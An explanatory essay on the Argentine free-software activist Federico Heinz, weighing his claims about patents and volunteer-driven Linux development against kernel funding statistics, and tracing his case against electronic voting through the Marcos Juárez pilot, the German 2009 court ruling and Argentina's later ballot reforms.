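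The best case for patents concerns new companies. *What Is a Patent Worth?* (Farre-Mensa, Hegde and Ljungqvist, 2020) compared American start-ups whose first applications happened to go to lenient or strict examiners. Five years later, those that had won a patent through a lenient examiner had on average 55% higher growth in employment and 80% higher growth in sales. They also produced more and better inventions, mainly because a patent helped them raise money. Some of these gains may have come at the expense of rivals, so the results do not prove that patents increase innovation overall.

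A patent can be very useful to a young firm looking for investors, even if its first product soon becomes obsolete. Heinz also confuses the product with the technique in his point about obsolescence. A phone may be out of date in three years, but a patented method inside it may be used in every later model.

### Are talent and effort enough?

Heinz said in the interview that in the world of free software, "talent and effort is all you need" for an idea to prosper. He argued that success in the proprietary world depends on capital and the marketing budget. As proof, he named the Linux kernel developers Linus Torvalds, Marcelo Tosatti, Alan Cox and Christoph Hellwig.

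Companies now pay for most work on the kernel. In *Development statistics for 6.19*, Corbet (2026) counted 14,344 changes by 2,141 developers in the version released that February, and identified 227 employers that supported the work. Developers known to have no employer wrote 3.9% of the changes. Even if everyone whose employer is unknown was also a volunteer, volunteers would have written less than 14%.

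Maintainers, the senior developers who decide which changes go in, are even more likely to have company backing. The table compares the two groups using Corbet's figures.

| Employer | Share of changes written | Share of maintainers' approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | 11.1% | 9.5% |
| Google | 7.7% | 9.9% |
| Red Hat | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| Meta | 2.6% | 11.8% |
| Arm | 1.4% | 8.9% |
| No employer | 3.9% | 1.6% |
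| Unknown | 9.8% | 3.1% |

Meta's influence comes mostly from employing people who review other companies' code. The pattern was similar the year before in version 6.15, where LWN, the news site that compiles these statistics, found that one change in eight passed through a maintainer at Meta.

This doesn't mean that companies can simply buy a place in the kernel. Torvalds started it as a student in 1991, and employers often hire people who have already proved themselves in public. Newcomers still arrive in large numbers. Vaughan-Nichols (2026) reports in *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever and delivers faster storage* that version 7.3, released in October 2026, had 3,021 contributors, 807 of them new. But of the 5,424 people who first contributed between 2019 and mid-2022, Corbet found that 36% took part in only one release and just under 20% were still contributing in 2025.

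Torvalds and Cox, Heinz's own examples, also had backers. Torvalds has worked since 2003 for an industry-funded body that is now the Linux Foundation, and Cox worked for Red Hat and then Intel. They were noticed for their talent, but they could spend years on the kernel because they drew salaries. Hardware makers have a reason to pay for this work, since their chips sell better if Linux supports them.

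Projects without such sponsors can struggle even when their programmers are very good. OpenSSL, a free program that encrypts traffic for much of the web, had a serious security flaw called Heartbleed that became public in 2014. Marquess (2014), who handled the project's finances, wrote in *Of Money, Responsibility, and Pride* that OpenSSL had only one full-time developer and usually received about $2,000 a year in donations.

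## Why did he oppose electronic voting?

Heinz opposed electronic voting because voters cannot check what a machine does with their votes. He objected to casting votes on a computer, but not to officials using computers to count paper votes or publish the results.

Vía Libre took up electronic voting in 2003, when the southern city of Ushuaia held what Busaniche calls Argentina's first trial, according to Notife's *Boleta Electrónica*. Busaniche (2020) writes in *Voto electrónico en Paraguay* that the foundation has researched voting technology and promoted debate about it ever since. In 2008 it published *Voto electrónico: los riesgos de una ilusión* ("Electronic voting: the risks of an illusion"), a 139-page collection that she and Heinz edited. Heinz had already set out his reasoning in a 2006 essay on whether electronic voting improves democracy. The free-software developer Gunnar Wolf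 quotes the essay at length in his chapter *Voto electrónico*.

### Why publishing the source code is not enough

Heinz opposed all electronic voting machines, including those with public source code. He argued that only a few specialists in the world could audit one, and that they would need help from the manufacturer and all its suppliers. Even they could not guarantee that every program was correct. On election day, someone would also have to verify that each machine was running the version they had audited. Voters would therefore have to trust experts instead of a company. Heinz considered it essential that anyone who can read, write and do simple arithmetic be able to check the count, as they can with paper ballots.

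Heinz asked more of electronic voting than of other government software. If a payroll program makes a mistake, employees can compare their payslips with what they were owed. A secret ballot rules out that kind of check, because nobody may keep a record of who voted for whom. If a voting machine runs a faulty or dishonest program, the stored votes may look normal.

Wolf supports the argument with a demonstration that the American programmer Ken Thompson described in 1984. A compiler translates source code into binary, and a doctored one can add a back door that appears nowhere in the source. Wolf also cites American researchers who showed that an attacker with brief access to a widely used Diebold voting machine could reprogram it to give false results. In Brazil, the electoral court invited specialists to attack its machines in 2009. One of them used cheap home-made equipment to work out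 people's votes from the machines' electromagnetic emissions, but could not change any results. These cases show that the machines had weaknesses, but not that anyone had exploited those weaknesses to steal an election.

Heinz's alternative was a paper form listing all the parties. Voters would mark it in ink, an optical scanner would count the marks, and officials could check the total by hand. This would give a fast result and keep evidence people can read. But a scanner is a computer too, so the paper protects voters only if officials recount some of the forms, even when nobody has complained.

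### The Marcos Juárez election

In September 2010, the year before Córdoba province was due to elect a governor, the city of Marcos Juárez held the province's first electronic vote to choose its municipal authorities. Two non-profits, FUNDEPS and Ciudadanos 365, sent observers and surveyed voters. Murúa, Mosquera and colleagues (2010) published the findings in *Reforma Electoral y la experiencia del uso de nuevas tecnologías de información*, along with essays by Heinz and three others.

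In the survey, 34.8% of voters rated their experience with the machines very good and 49.1% good, and 77.7% wanted to use the system in the 2011 election for governor. But 22% thought it endangered the secrecy of the vote, and the same share thought it did not help reduce the risk of fraud. The observers did not publish the sample size, but their percentages all fit 112 respondents, which would mean a margin of error of up to nine points even if they had picked people at random.

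Heinz agreed that the election had been a success. Voting was orderly, the count was fast, and the parties and the public accepted the result. But he denied that it had been a useful test of the technology. He argued that a pilot should look for the conditions in which a system breaks down, because it can show that the system is unreliable but not that it is reliable.

Heinz considered the conditions in Marcos Juárez ideal. The city had few voters, good infrastructure and a well-educated population, and the winning party had a large lead. The supplier was hoping for a much bigger contract the next year and needed to avoid mistakes in front of the provincial press. Heinz also complained that the electoral board's audit had consisted of letting the company's staff demonstrate the machines.

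Heinz argued that anyone able to rig the machines would have had good reason not to do so in Marcos Juárez. A clean local election would win the system public trust, and the provincial election, with 125 times as many voters, was a more valuable target.

### How much can a successful pilot prove?

A successful pilot may prove little, as a calculation with invented numbers (not Heinz's) shows. Suppose that before the pilot the system is equally likely to be sound or flawed. A sound system gets through an easy election without visible trouble 99% of the time, and a flawed one 95% of the time. After a success, the probability that the system is sound rises only from 50% to about 51% (0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.95)). After a failure, the probability that it is flawed rises from 50% to about 83% (0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.01)).

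Ten successful pilots of the same kind in a row would raise the probability that the system is sound to only about 60%, if the tests were independent. A single success on a harder test, one that a flawed system would pass only half the time, would do more, raising the probability to 66%. But if someone is saving the fraud for a bigger election, a rigged system will pass small pilots as often as a sound one, so running more of them won't expose the fraud.

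Heinz went too far in saying that Marcos Juárez had taught nothing new about the machines except that they work in ideal conditions. Murúa and colleagues report that machines repeatedly stopped without warning, because of either faults or voters' mistakes. Polling staff or the supplier's technicians had to step in, which caused delays. Some polling stations opened late because staff had trouble getting started. Older voters struggled with the screens, and some needed so much help that their votes may not have stayed secret. About a quarter of those surveyed had received no training.

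The machines did not always work even in ideal conditions. This supports Heinz's warning against using them across the province, where many polling stations would be far from a technician. The observers did not count the stoppages, so nobody can estimate how often they would happen in a larger election. Heinz mentioned that the company's staff had intervened often and without supervision. He used this to explain the good result, but it was also one of the pilot's main findings.

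### The case for the machines

Martín Juárez Ferrer, a lawyer at FUNDEPS, argued for electronic voting in the same collection. Under the old system, each party had its own ballot listing its candidates for every office. Voters who wanted to split their vote between parties had to cut up the ballots without spoiling them. With the machine, they chose separately for each office, saw the full list of candidates and confirmed each choice. Juárez Ferrer thought this made people consider their votes more carefully. He pointed out that the Radical party came fourth in the race for mayor and council but second in the race for the city's court of auditors.

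That result shows that people split their votes, but not that they thought harder about them. A paper ballot that lists all the parties under each office would also make it easy to split votes. The screen's one advantage over paper is that it can warn voters who are about to leave an office blank by mistake.

Juárez Ferrer also had doubts. The election cost five to six times as much as a traditional one, and the provincial government paid for it. The province could spread the price of the machines over several elections, although Wolf points out that it would have to maintain and guard them in between. Juárez Ferrer largely agreed with Heinz on the point that mattered most to Heinz. He conceded that the system required enormous trust in a private company, and that it seemed practically impossible to check fully that the machine had recorded what each voter wanted without breaking the secrecy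 of the vote.

Fernando Pastawski, a computer scientist, illustrated the problem with a machine that displays "You have chosen B" while adding a vote for A. He wrote that a printed record would help if voters could see it before it went into a ballot box. He still opposed replacing paper voting, because the machine could fail or cheat in ways that even security specialists might not foresee.

Andrés Piazza, a lawyer who had joined the observers in Marcos Juárez, wanted computers used before and after the vote, especially for the provisional count, but not for casting votes. He backed a proposal that the mathematics and physics faculty of the Universidad Nacional de Córdoba and several civil organisations had sent to the province's highest court. It would let anyone follow the count online as it happened and see scanned images of each polling station's results. People who had watched the count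 at their own polling station could then check that the authorities had published the right figures. This fits Heinz's position, since he objected only to computerising the vote itself.

### The German ruling

Piazza based his argument on a decision by Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. In its *Judgment of the Second Senate of 3 March 2009*, the court ruled that when an election uses electronic voting machines, citizens must be able to check the essential steps in casting votes and working out the result "reliably and without special expert knowledge".

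The case concerned the 2005 election to the Bundestag, the German parliament. The voting machines stored votes only in electronic memory, so neither voters nor polling staff could verify that the machines had recorded them correctly. The machines could print the totals, but nobody could check the calculation behind them. The court's press release, *Use of voting computers in 2005 Bundestag election unconstitutional* (2009), adds that official testing of the machines cannot make up for this. The court also rejected speed as a justification, because the constitution does not require a result soon after the polls close and paper counts usually gave a provisional one within hours. It let the election stand because nothing suggested that the machines had malfunctioned or been manipulated.

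The court's reasoning is close to that in Heinz's 2006 essay, though no source suggests that the court knew of the essay. Heinz knew of the judgment, because Wolf quotes it in Spanish from a text Heinz wrote in 2009. The judgment had no legal force in Argentina, but Piazza thought that Argentine law contained the same principles.

However, the court said that voting machines could meet the requirement if they also recorded votes in some other way that people could check. A machine that prints a readable ballot might therefore be acceptable. This position was more permissive than that of Heinz, who called computerising the act of voting "extremely dangerous". If voters read the printed ballots and officials count enough of them by hand, they have a good chance of catching a rigged program. Heinz's objection is much weaker against such a system than against one that keeps votes only in memory.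 He would have to argue instead from cost, the secrecy of the vote, and the likelihood that people would skip the checks.

### Which ballots did Argentina choose?

Córdoba used paper ballots in its 2011 election for governor, despite the survey in Marcos Juárez. A provincial law of December 2008 had already introduced a single paper ballot listing all the parties, with electronic voting to be phased in later. Heinz's 2010 essay came too late to explain the choice of paper, and no source credits him with influencing it. Only the town of La Falda voted electronically on 7 August 2011, according to Zovatto (2012) in *Reflexiones sobre la implementación de la Boleta Única de Sufragio*, a collection of comments and observers' reports.

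Observers surveyed 243 voters in La Falda. Of these, 92% found the system easy, though 86% thought people needed help to use it. While 85% wanted it across the province, only 60% thought it reliable, so at least a quarter wanted the whole province to use a system they had not called reliable. Popularity is therefore a poor guide to whether voters trust a machine, let alone whether they should.

Politicians and officials were divided too. Ernesto Martínez, a national deputy, cited the German court's arguments as a reason for caution and wanted to improve the paper ballot first. Javier Lafuente, from the provincial ombudsman's office, saw electronic voting as a way to avoid disputes over the count and pointed to Brazil's fast results. He wanted the parties' computer specialists to inspect the software, a safeguard Heinz had rejected as inadequate.

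The paper ballot had problems of its own. It had one box for governor and another for a party's full list, and observers suspected that many voters marked the governor box when they meant to choose the full list. This would explain the large number of blank votes for legislators and auditors. Counting was also complicated, and observers from the Organization of American States saw polling staff spend about an hour on closing procedures before they could start counting.

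Electronic voting later spread to a few more places in the province. La Voz de San Justo's *Schiaretti ganó en las tres ciudades cordobesas donde se utilizó la boleta* reported that in a later election for governor, Marcos Juárez, La Falda and Cosquín were the first three cities in Córdoba's interior to have near-final results, about two hours after voting ended. Training was still a problem when Villa Carlos Paz first voted electronically in 2023. The practice machines arrived late, and La Voz (2023) cited local estimates that only about 6,000 of the 58,914 voters had tried them.

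In 2016, the national Chamber of Deputies approved an electronic ballot. The business newspaper El Cronista explains that in the system already used locally in Argentina, a machine prints the vote on thermal paper and records it on a chip in the ballot. Voters can read the print but not the chip, so officials would have to count the printed votes to check that the two matched. Busaniche told Notife that no existing system could guarantee secrecy, integrity and the ability to audit the result. Sebastián Uchitel, who directed a computer science institute in Buenos Aires, argued that nobody can write software without errors and that any error can be a vulnerability. Other specialists signed a public statement against the plan, and El Cronista reported that an independent group had tested the system used in the city of Buenos Aires and reached similar conclusions.

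The plan did not become law. Vía Libre continued its campaign with a second book, *Voto electrónico: una solución en busca de problemas* ("Electronic voting: a solution in search of problems"), which Busaniche compiled. The sources found do not show that Heinz helped defeat the 2016 proposal.

Argentina has used a single paper ballot in national elections since 2025. It resembles the form Heinz proposed in 2006, but no evidence connects the two. An opinion article, Perfil's *BUP* (2026), argues that the change failed to deliver the simpler, cheaper voting its supporters had promised. The cost per voter rose from 658 pesos in 2023 to 1,445 in 2025, more people spoiled their ballots, and turnout did not improve. Citizens can check paper more easily than a machine, but paper is not necessarily cheap or easy to use.

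The rules may soon change again. On 26 November 2026 the Senate voted 43 to 29 for a reform that keeps the paper ballot and suspends the 2027 primaries, as Muñoz (2026) reports in *El Gobierno consiguió en el Senado la media sanción a la reforma*. The bill still needs the Chamber of Deputies' approval. It would also add a box to vote for a party's full list, the feature that apparently confused voters in Córdoba in 2011.
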